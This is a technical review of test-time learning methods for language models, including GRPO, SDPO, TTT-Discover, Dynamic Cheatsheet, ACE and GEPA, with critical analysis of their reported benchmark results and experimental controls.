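Code either passes its tests or fails them, so a program can supply the reward for GRPO. In a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the score that GRPO gives attempt i, called its advantage, is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G

In the database example, with four successes in 16, this gave +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. Some versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would change these values to +1.73 and −0.58. Mirtaheri and colleagues skip this division but limit how far a single update can shift a token's probability.

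GRPO gives the same credit to every token in an attempt. In a successful query, the division by 100 gets +0.75, but so do the column names, the brackets and any unnecessary steps. The useful part stands out only over many attempts.

GRPO gets no gradient from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, which is a serious limit on hard tasks. With 16 attempts per group, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time fails every attempt in about 19 percent of groups. That share rises to 85 percent at a success rate of 1 percent, and to 98 percent at 0.1 percent. GRPO is good at making occasional successes more frequent, but it can't start improving on a task until at least one attempt succeeds.

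Many deployed agents don't get 16 attempts at a task. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes the more common situation, in which the agent tries a task once and the user gives one piece of feedback and moves on. When a group contains only one attempt, its advantage is always zero, because its reward equals the group average. GRPO therefore suits agents that can rerun a task in a sandbox, as Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents could.

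### Learning from the error message

A failed program usually returns more than a zero. It may come with an error message, the line that crashed or the test that went wrong. SDPO, the self-distillation method that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trains on this text in four steps:

1. The model makes an attempt y at question x.
2. The environment returns feedback f. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the system adds that solution to f.
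3. The same model, now called the self-teacher, reads x and f and goes through y again. It writes nothing new. At each position, the system records which next tokens the model now considers probable.
4. A gradient step moves the model's probabilities without f towards its probabilities with f.

The loss is

L = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the attempt before position t, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The gradient flows only through the left-hand side. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

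In effect, each possible next token gets an advantage equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with feedback to its probability without it. In the Electronics price query, for example, the model might give a 10 percent probability to a division sign after the column `prc` and 90 percent to ending the expression. Adding the feedback that the answer was 100 times too high might change these to 60 and 40 percent. The division sign would then get an advantage of ln 6 = +1.79 and the ending ln(4/9) = −0.81. Tokens whose probability doesn't change get zero. This works even if all 16 attempts failed, provided that the model can interpret the feedback.

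Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on single competition problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves. For each of the nine hardest, the frozen model had less than a 3 percent chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. At that rate, GRPO in groups of 16 would get a gradient from at most about one group in 130. With 2,750 attempts per problem, SDPO found a solution in 53.2 percent of runs, compared with 41.5 percent for independent attempts by the frozen model and 35.6 percent for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt.

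The conversation is a simple text memory, yet it did worse than having no memory at all. After about a thousand attempts it started to run out of room, and the oldest feedback began to drop out. A memory that selected or condensed the feedback might have done better. Nine problems is also a very small sample, and the researchers had dropped every problem that none of the three methods solved.

On 78 percent of the problems, SDPO's self-teacher never succeeded when asked to write a solution itself, so SDPO was not learning from a teacher that already knew the answers. The self-teacher could apparently identify local mistakes without being able to solve the whole problem, and many small corrections added up. SDPO was the only method to solve one of the problems, which took 321 attempts and 20 updates.

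SDPO depends on how well the model learns in context. It did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and any model would learn the wrong correction from misleading feedback. It is also less stable, because the teacher changes along with the student. When the two had the same weights, training eventually diverged, so the researchers used a teacher that changes more slowly. On the task streams of Mirtaheri and colleagues, SDPO had mixed effects when added to a text memory, whereas GRPO helped on average.

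### One problem, 25,600 attempts

Some problems need only one excellent answer, however bad the other attempts are. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a method designed for such problems. It trains an adapter for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on one problem at a time, and it needs a graded reward, such as the speed of a program. A run has 50 steps of 512 attempts each and costs about $500.

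TTT-Discover differs from GRPO in two ways. The first is how it weights rewards. To calculate an attempt's advantage, it takes e^(βR), where R is the attempt's reward, divides by the group's average e^(βR), and subtracts 1. For three attempts with rewards 1, 2 and 3, GRPO's advantages are −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, TTT-Discover's are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60 (leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the original model). TTT-Discover therefore discourages the middle attempt, which GRPO would leave alone. It adjusts β during training because a high value makes early training unstable.

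The other change is that most attempts start from an earlier solution. The system stores these solutions and puts one into the prompt for the model to improve. It favours solutions that scored well or led to others that did, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

The system set several records in January 2026. In a competition to speed up an operation used in protein-structure prediction, its best program ran in 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The system also improved the known bound on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, although the frozen model also beat the earlier bound, reaching 0.380906 in 25,600 attempts. The system did not significantly beat the best human in a second chip-programming contest, fell short of the existing record on one mathematical inequality, and only matched the record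 for packing circles into a square.

To find out what produced the gains, the researchers removed parts of the method on the H100 problem. The timings are their own and differ slightly from the official ones.

| Earlier solutions in the prompt | Weight updates | Best runtime, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 5,352 |
| no | yes | 5,274 |
| yes | no | 2,061 |
| yes | yes | 1,203 |

The store of solutions is a text memory, and on its own it helped far more than weight updates alone, which barely helped when every attempt started from scratch. Once the model was building on earlier solutions, training cut the runtime by another 42 percent and brought it below the human record. The table covers one problem and apparently one run of each version, but it is hard to credit the improvement to weight updates alone.

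A follow-up, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, not the much larger model that writes the solutions.

### Why a trained model still gains from specialising

GPT-2's gains on code are easy to explain, because it had seen little of the Pile's code before. The gains for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, are puzzling, because its developers had already trained it on the entire Pile. When Hardt and Sun trained GPT-Neo again on a few neighbours from the Pile, its loss still fell, though by less than GPT-2's.

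Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Specialization after Generalization* that even large models are underparameterised, meaning they have too few weights to fit everything at once. For example, a model might have a single adjustable number that should be 2 for task A and 4 for task B. The best compromise is 3, which is off by one on both. A little training on examples of A moves the number to 2 and removes the error on A. The error on B doubles, but that doesn't matter if the next question is about A. A model with two numbers would have fitted both tasks from the start and gained nothing from specialising.

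Their formal version assumes that a network represents concepts as directions in its internal space. Any one input involves only a few concepts, so a brief round of training can concentrate the model's capacity on those. They checked part of this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by training a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal states into separate features. They found that related images shared a small set of concepts.

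Three other results fit the compromise picture. Rannen-Triki and colleagues found that a model that kept its updates from one book often did worse at the start of the next one than a frozen model. Clark and colleagues found that fast weights helped less as models grew. On ARC, a separate adapter for each puzzle beat a shared one. On BIG-Bench Hard, though, Akyürek and colleagues got better results with a shared adapter. Practice on ordering five objects helped with ordering three, so those tasks weren't competing for capacity.

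The main alternative to the capacity explanation is that updates help because the material is new to the model, and this accounts for several of the largest gains. GPT-2 gained most on text it had not trained on, and Rannen-Triki and colleagues also found that updates helped most on the least familiar text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat the two explanations as separate benefits of test-time training: more effective capacity for familiar material, and better generalisation to new problems. The capacity argument is most convincing for GPT-Neo, but some of that gain may come from duplicates, since about 4 percent of test passages had a near-exact copy in the index. The argument isn't needed to explain the gains from SDPO and TTT-Discover, because the checker provides information that was never in the training data.

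If a model specialises by giving up accuracy on other tasks, resetting its weights after each task makes sense when the next task is unrelated, but discards useful training when the next task is similar. A system that serves mixed requests would have to decide case by case. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) trains a policy to make this decision by choosing among several ways of updating and reusing adapters from earlier queries. No single update method worked well across its tasks. On a measure the paper calls utility, the learned policy scored nearly twice as high as answering without updates.

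## Dynamic Cheatsheet: a memory the model writes for itself

One of the best-known text memories is Dynamic Cheatsheet, which Suzgun and colleagues posted in April 2025 and published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. In this method, a model answers a stream of questions and keeps one document of notes, which it reads before every answer and rewrites as it goes.

The experiments used models from 2024, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best. Their scores are out of date, but the comparisons between conditions still help separate the effect of the memory from the effect of everything else added with it.

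### The two variants

A single language model plays two roles, each with its own prompt. As generator (Gen) it answers questions, and as curator (Cur) it maintains the memory. In the cumulative variant, called DC-Cu, Mᵢ is the memory at the moment question xᵢ arrives:

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The model first answers the question using its current memory. The curator then reads the question and the answer and writes the next version of the memory. It keeps whatever might help with other questions, corrects or deletes entries that a better method has replaced, and tries to keep the memory short. The curator prompt that Suzgun and colleagues print allows about 2,000 to 2,500 words. Each entry has a description, a worked example or piece of code, tags for the questions it came from, and a count of how often it has helped. Because the curator rewrites the whole memory every time,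 anything it doesn't copy is lost.

The curator has no access to correct answers, which limits what it can add to the memory. In the database example, the grader's rejection revealed that prices were in cents, which the model could not have guessed. Dynamic Cheatsheet gets no such feedback and can draw only on the questions, the model's reasoning and the output of any Python code the model runs.

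The cumulative variant has two drawbacks. It can't adjust its notes to a question until after answering it, and a past answer disappears unless the curator wrote it down. The retrieval variant, DC-RS, keeps every past question and answer in a separate store and changes the order of the steps:

Rᵢ = Retr(xᵢ, {(xⱼ, yⱼ)}ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎, 3)

Mᵢ = Cur(Mᵢ₋₁, xᵢ, Rᵢ)

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Retr compares the new question's embedding with those of all earlier questions and retrieves the three closest, along with the model's answers to them, right or wrong. The curator uses these cases to rewrite the memory before the generator answers.

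In this order, the curator reads the new question before the generator answers it, and is prompted to write a memory that will help with it. The model therefore works on each question twice, once as curator and once as generator. Some of the benefit could come from this extra pass, even if the three past cases were useless. The paper has no control for this, such as a run in which the curator sees the question but no past cases.

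### Finding a solver for the Game of 24

The most striking result comes from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10 of 100 puzzles with a plain prompt.

With the memory switched on, GPT-4o wrote a Python program early in the sequence that tried every combination. The search is small, with at most 7,680 expressions, because four numbers have 24 possible orders, the three operations between them can be chosen in 64 ways, and the brackets can be placed in five ways. The curator didn't need an answer key to recognise that the method worked, since it's easy to check whether an expression equals 24. It saved the method as a "Game 24 Solver Strategy", with general steps, a worked example and the code.

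From then on the program was in the prompt, and GPT-4o reused roughly the same code for later puzzles. It solved 93 percent of them with the cumulative variant and 99 percent with the retrieval variant. By the end of the retrieval run, the entry's use count was 99.

A score of 99 allows only one failure, so nearly all the learning must have happened within the first few puzzles. Suzgun and colleagues also compared successive versions of the memory word by word and found that it changed little after the first few puzzles.

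The experiment is therefore closer to one observation than to a hundred, because the score depends mostly on whether the model finds the program early and the curator keeps it. This happened in both of GPT-4o's runs but not in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand and scored 14 percent with either variant, compared with 12 percent with a plain prompt.

Claude could find such a method on another test, Math Equation Balancer, which consists of 250 equations with missing operators, such as 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6. It stored a reusable routine, and its score rose from 56.4 percent with an empty memory to 100 percent with the cumulative variant.

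Suzgun and colleagues also tried pasting the three most similar past cases into the prompt, with no curator. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on Math Equation Balancer but only 6 percent on the Game of 24. A likely reason is that most of the balancing cases showed a method that worked, since GPT-4o already solved 88 percent of those problems without a memory. It solved only 19 percent of the Game of 24 problems that way, so most of those cases showed a method that failed, and there was no curator to pick out the ones that worked.

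### How much of the gain comes from the prompt

The plain baseline's prompt asks for an answer in a fixed format. All the memory variants use a much more detailed prompt that also tells the model to plan its approach, check intermediate steps and write Python where needed. The system then runs that code. To separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the memory, Dynamic Cheatsheet also tests the detailed prompt with "(empty cheatsheet)" in place of the memory.

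AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a high-school competition with 30 questions a year across two exams. On the 2024 questions, Claude scored 23.3 percent (7 of 30) with the plain prompt, 36.7 percent (11) in the control, which used the full prompt and an empty memory, and 50.0 percent (15) with the cumulative memory. Half of the improvement therefore appeared before Claude had retained anything, although the paper's abstract reports that accuracy more than doubled once Claude began retaining algebraic insights.

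The tables give the results for both models in percent. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro contains professional-level questions. Both benchmarks are multiple choice.

**Claude 3.5 Sonnet**

| Test (questions) | Plain prompt | Full prompt, empty memory | Three raw past cases | Cumulative | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 23.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
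| AIME 2025 (30) | 6.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2020–24 (133) | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering (250) | 61.2 | 57.2 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| MMLU-Pro Physics (250) | 74.0 | 75.6 | 80.4 | 77.6 | 82.0 |

**GPT-4o**

| Test (questions) | Plain prompt | Full prompt, empty memory | Three raw past cases | Cumulative | Retrieval |
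|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2020–24 (133) | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 57.1 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering (250) | 53.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 44.0 | 51.2 |
| MMLU-Pro Physics (250) | 75.6 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 70.4 | 75.2 |

The largest of the three AIME sets, with 133 questions, is the most informative. Claude answered 9 correctly with the plain prompt, 40 with the full prompt and an empty memory, and 54 with the retrieval variant, so 31 of the 45 additional correct answers came from the prompt and 14 from the memory. Pasting in three past cases gave 52, only two fewer than the retrieval variant, so the curator added very little. GPT-4o answered one more question correctly with the retrieval variant than with the empty memory, and five fewer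 with the cumulative variant.

Claude's plain score on this set is also suspiciously low. It solved 7 of the 30 questions from 2024 but only 9 of the 133 from 2020 to 2024, which would mean it solved almost none of the earlier ones. Whatever the cause, this is another reason to measure gains against the empty-memory baseline.

The best evidence that memory helps Claude is in the bottom three rows, which cover science and engineering questions. The retrieval variant beat the empty memory there by 8.6, 10.4 and 6.4 points, and brute-force code is unlikely to help much on such questions. GPT-4o doesn't show this pattern. Its score on MMLU-Pro Engineering fell from 53.2 percent with a plain prompt to 44.0 percent with the cumulative memory, or 23 fewer correct answers. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the memory is less useful where the model's knowledge has gaps and its notes are unreliable.

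GPT-4o's GPQA scores are inconsistent in both the preprint and the later EACL version. In the text of both, the retrieval variant scores 58.1 percent, but in the results table the cumulative variant has that score and retrieval has 57.1. The figures above follow the table. The difference is two questions out of 198, so GPT-4o gained almost nothing either way.

The paper reports no error bars, though differences of this size need them. With 30 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about nine points, so Claude's gain from 11 to 15 correct answers on AIME 2024 could easily be chance. Claude also gained four questions on AIME 2025, which makes a real effect more likely. The researchers say cost kept them from repeating every experiment, though they also put their total spending at about $100. They say some preliminary repeats showed consistent trends.

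### Raw history and majority votes

Instead of using a curator, the system could paste the entire history into the prompt. Suzgun and colleagues tested this raw replay on the two 30-question AIME sets. Claude scored 26.7 percent on the 2024 set, which looks like a small gain over the plain prompt, and 6.7 percent on the 2025 set, which looks like no gain.

Raw replay used the full prompt, however, so it should also be compared with the empty memory. It clearly lowered scores. Over both years, Claude solved 10 of 60 questions with its full history in the prompt and 18 with the empty memory. GPT-4o solved 5 with its history, according to the results table, and 14 with the empty memory. (The text gives GPT-4o a lower score for 2024 than the table does, 6.7 percent instead of 13.3.) The old transcripts cancelled most of the benefit of the better instructions. They were the model's own attempts,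 most of them wrong, and nothing marked which ones were correct.

Memory might instead help only because it uses more computation, and majority voting tests this possibility. The researchers had Claude answer each AIME question three times and took the most common answer. With the full prompt, voting scored 33.3 percent on 2024 and 23.3 percent on 2025, no better than a single answer, while the cumulative memory scored 50.0 and 36.7 percent. Three answers used somewhat fewer tokens than the memory did, so the comparison is reasonably fair on computation. But a vote of three is a weak test, since it can only produce a majority when at least two answers agree. The result makes extra sampling a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

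### Small models and reasoning models

The smaller models gave mixed results. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 26.7 percent on AIME 2024 with an empty memory and 36.7 percent with the cumulative variant, but it gained nothing on AIME 2025. GPT-4o-mini scored 20.0 percent on AIME 2024 with an empty memory and 13.3 percent with either memory variant, and both variants also made it slightly worse on GPQA.

Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to model size. A small model produces too few correct solutions to fill a memory with good material, and it has trouble finding and applying what the memory contains. Both explanations are plausible. Giving a smaller model notes from a larger one would avoid the first problem, but this had mixed results.

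Model size doesn't explain all the results, though. On GPQA, Haiku gained 7.1 points over the empty memory with the retrieval variant, almost as much as the larger Claude model. GPT-4o gained nothing, and the other GPT model didn't benefit either. All the models received the same prompts, which may have suited one family better.

The paper also mentions two early reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1, which write out long chains of thought before answering. It calls their improvements "minimal or inconsistent" but gives no scores. It says their ability to generate solutions was too restricted, which is hard to accept because both were considerably better at competition mathematics than GPT-4o. It also says their solutions were far too long and verbose, which is a more convincing explanation because the curator has to condense them. A model that already plans and checks its work at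 length may also gain less from notes telling it to do so.

### Learning or discovering a tool?

The Game of 24 run is a clear case of test-time adaptation, but GPT-4o did not learn anything about the world. It could have written the same program at the first puzzle, and a developer could probably have got the same score by adding one line to the prompt telling it to solve the puzzle by brute-force search in Python. The paper does not include this control. If a run with that prompt scored 99 percent, the memory's contribution would be finding and storing that instruction.

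That is still useful, because a developer may not know in advance which line to write. But the jump from 10 to 99 percent is a poor guide to how much a memory will help where no such shortcut exists. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), a paper on a successor system, similarly observes that Dynamic Cheatsheet's improvements on single-question benchmarks often come from short, reusable heuristics and saved code.

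Part of the gain attributed to memory in the tables may be a second prompt effect, with the model writing its own instructions. The published excerpt of Claude's AIME notes after 20 questions has two main entries. In one, titled "Systematic Problem Analysis Framework", Claude advises stating the requirements, listing relevant theorems, breaking the problem into parts and considering a computational approach. In the other, it recommends verifying solutions in several ways, with code where possible. The excerpt also has a few more specific hints, such as looking for row and column patterns in grid-colouring problems, but most of it is general advice that overlaps with the full prompt.

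Claude's results on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are the best candidates for learning in a fuller sense. Suzgun and colleagues found that Claude stored compact reference guides to physics and engineering principles, and they cautiously suggest that these helped with related questions. But Claude wrote the guides from what it already knew. A formula may be easier to use when it is in the prompt, but the model would need feedback or new documents to get a formula it lacked or correct one it had wrong.

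The benefits depend heavily on how similar the questions are. Each of the two arithmetic tests repeats one problem with different numbers, so a single discovery helps with every later question. The researchers suggest that putting simple, typical problems first might speed up learning, but they did not test this.

### Tests on newer models

Researchers still use the design as a baseline. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (October 2026) ran the cumulative variant on open models such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The curator again judged success without seeing the reward. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026) included both variants in a comparison on Qwen3-32B and Granite-4.2-30B, with reasoning switched on.

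*Dynamic Ledger*, a Stanford course project report by Gu, Liu and Yen-Ko, tested both variants on a newer model, GPT-5, using 250 questions from each MMLU-Pro subject. Scores are in percent.

| Subject | Plain prompt | Cumulative | Retrieval | Full history | Three raw past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 64.8 | 63.6 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Physics | 83.2 | 85.2 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.6 |

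Seeing past cases raised GPT-5's score by six to eight points on the same kind of questions where GPT-4o's score had stayed flat or fallen. Raw cases worked as well as rewritten ones, so the curator added nothing to the gain. No run used an empty memory, so part of the gain could come from the full prompt. But the cumulative variant uses a similarly detailed prompt and barely changed the score, which suggests that the past cases mattered.

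This is a student report, so it deserves less weight than a refereed study. Suzgun mentored the project, so it isn't an independent check either. All methods saw the questions in a single shuffled order, and the report gives no error bars. The full-history and three-raw-cases methods have identical scores in both subjects, which is odd for two different methods. The report also describes Math Equation Balancer as a chemistry task, but it is arithmetic.

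Some of its other results confirm the limits of the original design. On DataSIR, a test of recognising sensitive information, GPT-5 scored 87 percent with a plain prompt, 84 with the cumulative variant and 87 with retrieval. On IneqMath, a set of 100 problems about inequalities, GPT-4o scored 48 percent without memory and 47 with either variant. Gu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro Engineering fell from 53.6 to 46.1 percent with the cumulative variant, a loss like the one in the original paper. Their AIME figures are weaker evidence of replication, because the scores for four of the five conditions match the original paper's to the decimal, and the students may have reused them.

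*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader range of models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and ran every test three times. Dynamic Cheatsheet averaged 62.7 percent across six benchmarks of mathematics, code and science. A much simpler method, in which the model tried the same question repeatedly and saw its earlier answers but got no feedback, averaged 66.8 percent.

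Both sides of the comparison had an unfair advantage. Tu and colleagues gave Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator the correct answers to past questions, which the original never had. The repeated attempts ran for 20 rounds and used about ten times as many tokens, and the reported score is from the best round, which can't be identified without knowing the answers. A single answer with the models' reasoning effort set to high is a better baseline. Its scores average 62.1 percent over the six benchmarks, about the same as Dynamic Cheatsheet's, although the two averages may not cover the same models. Dynamic Cheatsheet was ahead on four benchmarks and behind on two, including by 13 points on the olympiad problems of OmniMath. It gave these models no consistent gain, even though its curator was given correct answers.

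The same study also used Dynamic Cheatsheet within a single problem, to condense Claude 4.5 Sonnet's earlier attempts and its critiques of them. The condensed notes scored lower than the complete record on all three benchmarks, with 50.0 against 60.0 percent on AIME 2025, 51.6 against 57.8 on coding problems, and 46.0 against 50.5 on OmniMath. Tu and colleagues suspect that the summaries drop intermediate reasoning the model could still have used.

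GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on AIME when given raw transcripts, but not when given curated notes. GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet working from its own earlier attempts, did at least as well with the raw text as with curated notes. The tasks differ too much to prove a trend, but newer models may need curation less because they are better at finding what matters in a long, messy context.

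## How later systems edit, select and retrieve memory

Dynamic Cheatsheet uses one curator prompt to make nearly every decision about its memory. Later systems separate those decisions, so researchers can change one and hold the rest fixed. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes where a memory is kept, what form it takes and how the system manages it. The memories below are all text or code kept outside the model, so they differ mainly in form and management.

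### Rewriting the memory or editing its entries

A curator that rewrites the whole memory can lose most of it in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* calls this context collapse and reports a case on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, Spotify and Venmo. After 60 steps, Dynamic Cheatsheet's memory had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step, the curator cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent scored without memory.

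This is one case, and perhaps not a typical one. The memory was several times longer than the 2,000 to 2,500 words that Dynamic Cheatsheet's published curator prompt allows, so the curator may simply have been following its instruction to keep the memory short. But any system that regenerates its memory at every step runs the same risk.

The paper's own system, ACE, keeps a list of separate entries. Each has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the model has marked the entry as helpful or harmful. ACE handles each task in four steps:

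1. The generator attempts the task with the list in its prompt and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The reflector, another call to the same model, reads the attempt and any feedback and draws lessons from them, refining them over up to five rounds.
3. The curator writes only the new or changed entries.
4. Ordinary code merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing embeddings.

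In the database example, the curator would add a line saying that Office Products prices are in dollars and leave the line about Electronics and cents unchanged.

In an ablation with DeepSeek-V3.1, most of ACE's gain on AppWorld's normal test set depended on its itemised edits. The agent completed 63.7 percent of the tasks without a memory. When ACE first built a memory on the training tasks, the agent completed 67.3 percent if ACE rewrote the whole memory each time and 76.2 percent if it made itemised edits.

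ACE's lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. Averaged over AppWorld's two test sets and two measures of success, the agent scored 42.4 percent without a memory, 51.9 with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 59.5 with ACE. But ACE had practised on the training tasks before that test. When it started with an empty memory, it scored 56.1 percent, which reduces its lead from 7.6 points to 4.2.

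### Rewriting a prompt from its failures

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), introduced by Agrawal and colleagues in 2025, rewrites whole prompts but tests each new version before relying on it. As *Agentic Context Engineering* describes it, GEPA runs a prompt on training tasks and records what the agent did. A language model then reads these records, identifies which instructions led to the failures and proposes a revised prompt. GEPA scores the revision on a separate validation set and repeats the process from one of the better prompts found so far.

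"Pareto" refers to how the search chooses which prompts to keep. Suppose prompt A solves the first two of three validation tasks and prompt B solves only the third. A search that kept only the prompt with the best average score would discard B, even though B contains the only instruction that works on the third task. A Pareto search keeps both because each beats the other on at least one task, and a later revision can build on either.

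This testing takes many attempts. In one AppWorld run, 1,026 of GEPA's 1,455 attempts went to validation, enough for 18 passes through the 57 validation tasks. GEPA also needs a set of practice tasks before deployment, whereas ACE can start with the first task that arrives. But ACE adds entries without testing them, so whether they help becomes clear only in later tasks.

In the ACE paper's own comparison, with correct answers available to both methods, GEPA raised the AppWorld average from 42.4 to 46.4 percent and ACE raised it to 59.4 percent. On BIRD-SQL, which tests writing database queries, ACE scored only slightly higher than GEPA overall, 52.9 percent to 52.2, and GEPA scored higher on the moderate and challenging questions.

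The researchers argue that prompt optimisers such as GEPA favour short, general instructions and lose useful detail. But parts of the GEPA prompt they print for AppWorld are too specific. The prompt gives sound general advice on splitting bills, such as counting oneself among the people sharing the cost. It also tells the agent to label its payment requests "I paid for cable bill" and to file items from March under Rome and items from April under Santorini. These details evidently come from individual training tasks and would be wrong for most others.

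### Telling good attempts from bad ones

Any memory built from past attempts depends on knowing which of them succeeded. The table shows accuracy in percent on two financial tests with DeepSeek-V3.1. Both systems learned during the tests. In FiNER, the model tags items in company filings with one of 139 labels, and a wrong tag produces no error message. In Formula, the model does calculations based on financial concepts.

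| Test | Frozen model | Dynamic Cheatsheet, no answers | ACE, no answers | Dynamic Cheatsheet, correct answers | ACE, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER | 70.7 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 74.2 | 76.7 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 62.5 | 78.5 | 69.5 | 76.5 |

When given correct answers, Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE both outperformed the frozen model on both tests. Without them, Dynamic Cheatsheet did worse than the frozen model on both tests, and ACE did worse on FiNER. ACE's drop on FiNER may be specific to DeepSeek. On GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3, ACE without answers raised FiNER scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points, while Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered them by 3.5 to 10.8.

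On AppWorld, ACE scored almost as well without correct answers (57.2 percent) as with them (59.4 percent). The researchers explain that the agent already learns a good deal from whether its code crashes or runs. A later paper, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger difference on AppWorld with Qwen3.5-27B. The model completed 66 percent of tasks without a memory, 76 percent when ACE had correct solutions, and 65 percent when ACE didn't have them. Execution feedback therefore can't always replace correct answers, even on AppWorld.

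ReasoningBank (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge each attempt. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), it then distils general strategies from both successes and failures, and it improved results on web and coding benchmarks. However, a model may approve its own mistakes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues call this self-confirmation bias in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), and they replace the judge with a vote.

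TF-TTCL works on a frozen model. The model answers the question once with no randomness, then rewrites the question in four styles and answers each version. The system treats the most common answer as correct. Among the solutions that reach that answer, it picks the one with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one the model was most confident in. It does the same among the solutions with different answers, on the theory that a confident mistake is the most useful one to correct. The model then compares the two solutions and writes two rules, one on what to do and one on what to avoid. If all five answers differ, the system stores nothing.

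In one of the paper's examples, Henry and three friends share seven pizzas of eight slices each, so each person gets 56 ÷ 4 = 14 slices. The positive rule is to count everyone, including Henry, and the negative rule is to avoid dividing by the three friends alone. If most of the answers had left Henry out, the two rules would have been reversed, and later prompts would have included a warning against the correct method. *TTRL* can fail in the same way, but it stores the error in the weights instead of in a readable rule.

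TF-TTCL raised the score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 82.5 to 87.5 percent on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Much of that gain doesn't seem to depend on the rules' content. Picking rules at random instead of by relevance lowered the score by 0.08 points, the equivalent of one question. Without the process of comparing solutions, the system still gained 3.5 of the 5 points. Relevance mattered more on open-ended financial questions, but even there randomly picked rules gave about two-thirds of the improvement.

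Zheng and colleagues also conclude that negative rules are more valuable than positive ones. The evidence from GSM8K is very weak, since removing the negative rules led to eight fewer problems solved and removing the positive ones led to four fewer. The difference was clearer on the financial questions. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found no consistent benefit across environments from letting an agent learn from its own failures. Storing failures is reasonable when feedback shows what went wrong, but there is little evidence that it helps in general.

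### Raw attempts, strategies or code

A system can store the same experience at several levels of detail. For the database agent, it might keep the full transcript of the rejected query, a note that Electronics prices are in cents, or a general rule to check the unit of every price column. In *Experience Compression Spectrum*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) place memories, skills and rules on one such scale, from least to most compressed. They found that researchers who study agent memory and those who study agent skills rarely cite each other, although both try to extract reusable knowledge from past attempts.

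The strongest case for leaving experience uncompressed comes from Continual Learning Bench, which includes the database task. Asawa and colleagues tested systems on six kinds of work, including sales forecasting, poker and monitoring radio channels, and ran each system five times. The simplest system kept the full history in the prompt. Three others were built to manage memory: a notepad that the model updated itself, ACE, and Mem0, which extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. The last two were coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which keep one long conversation and condense it automatically as it grows.

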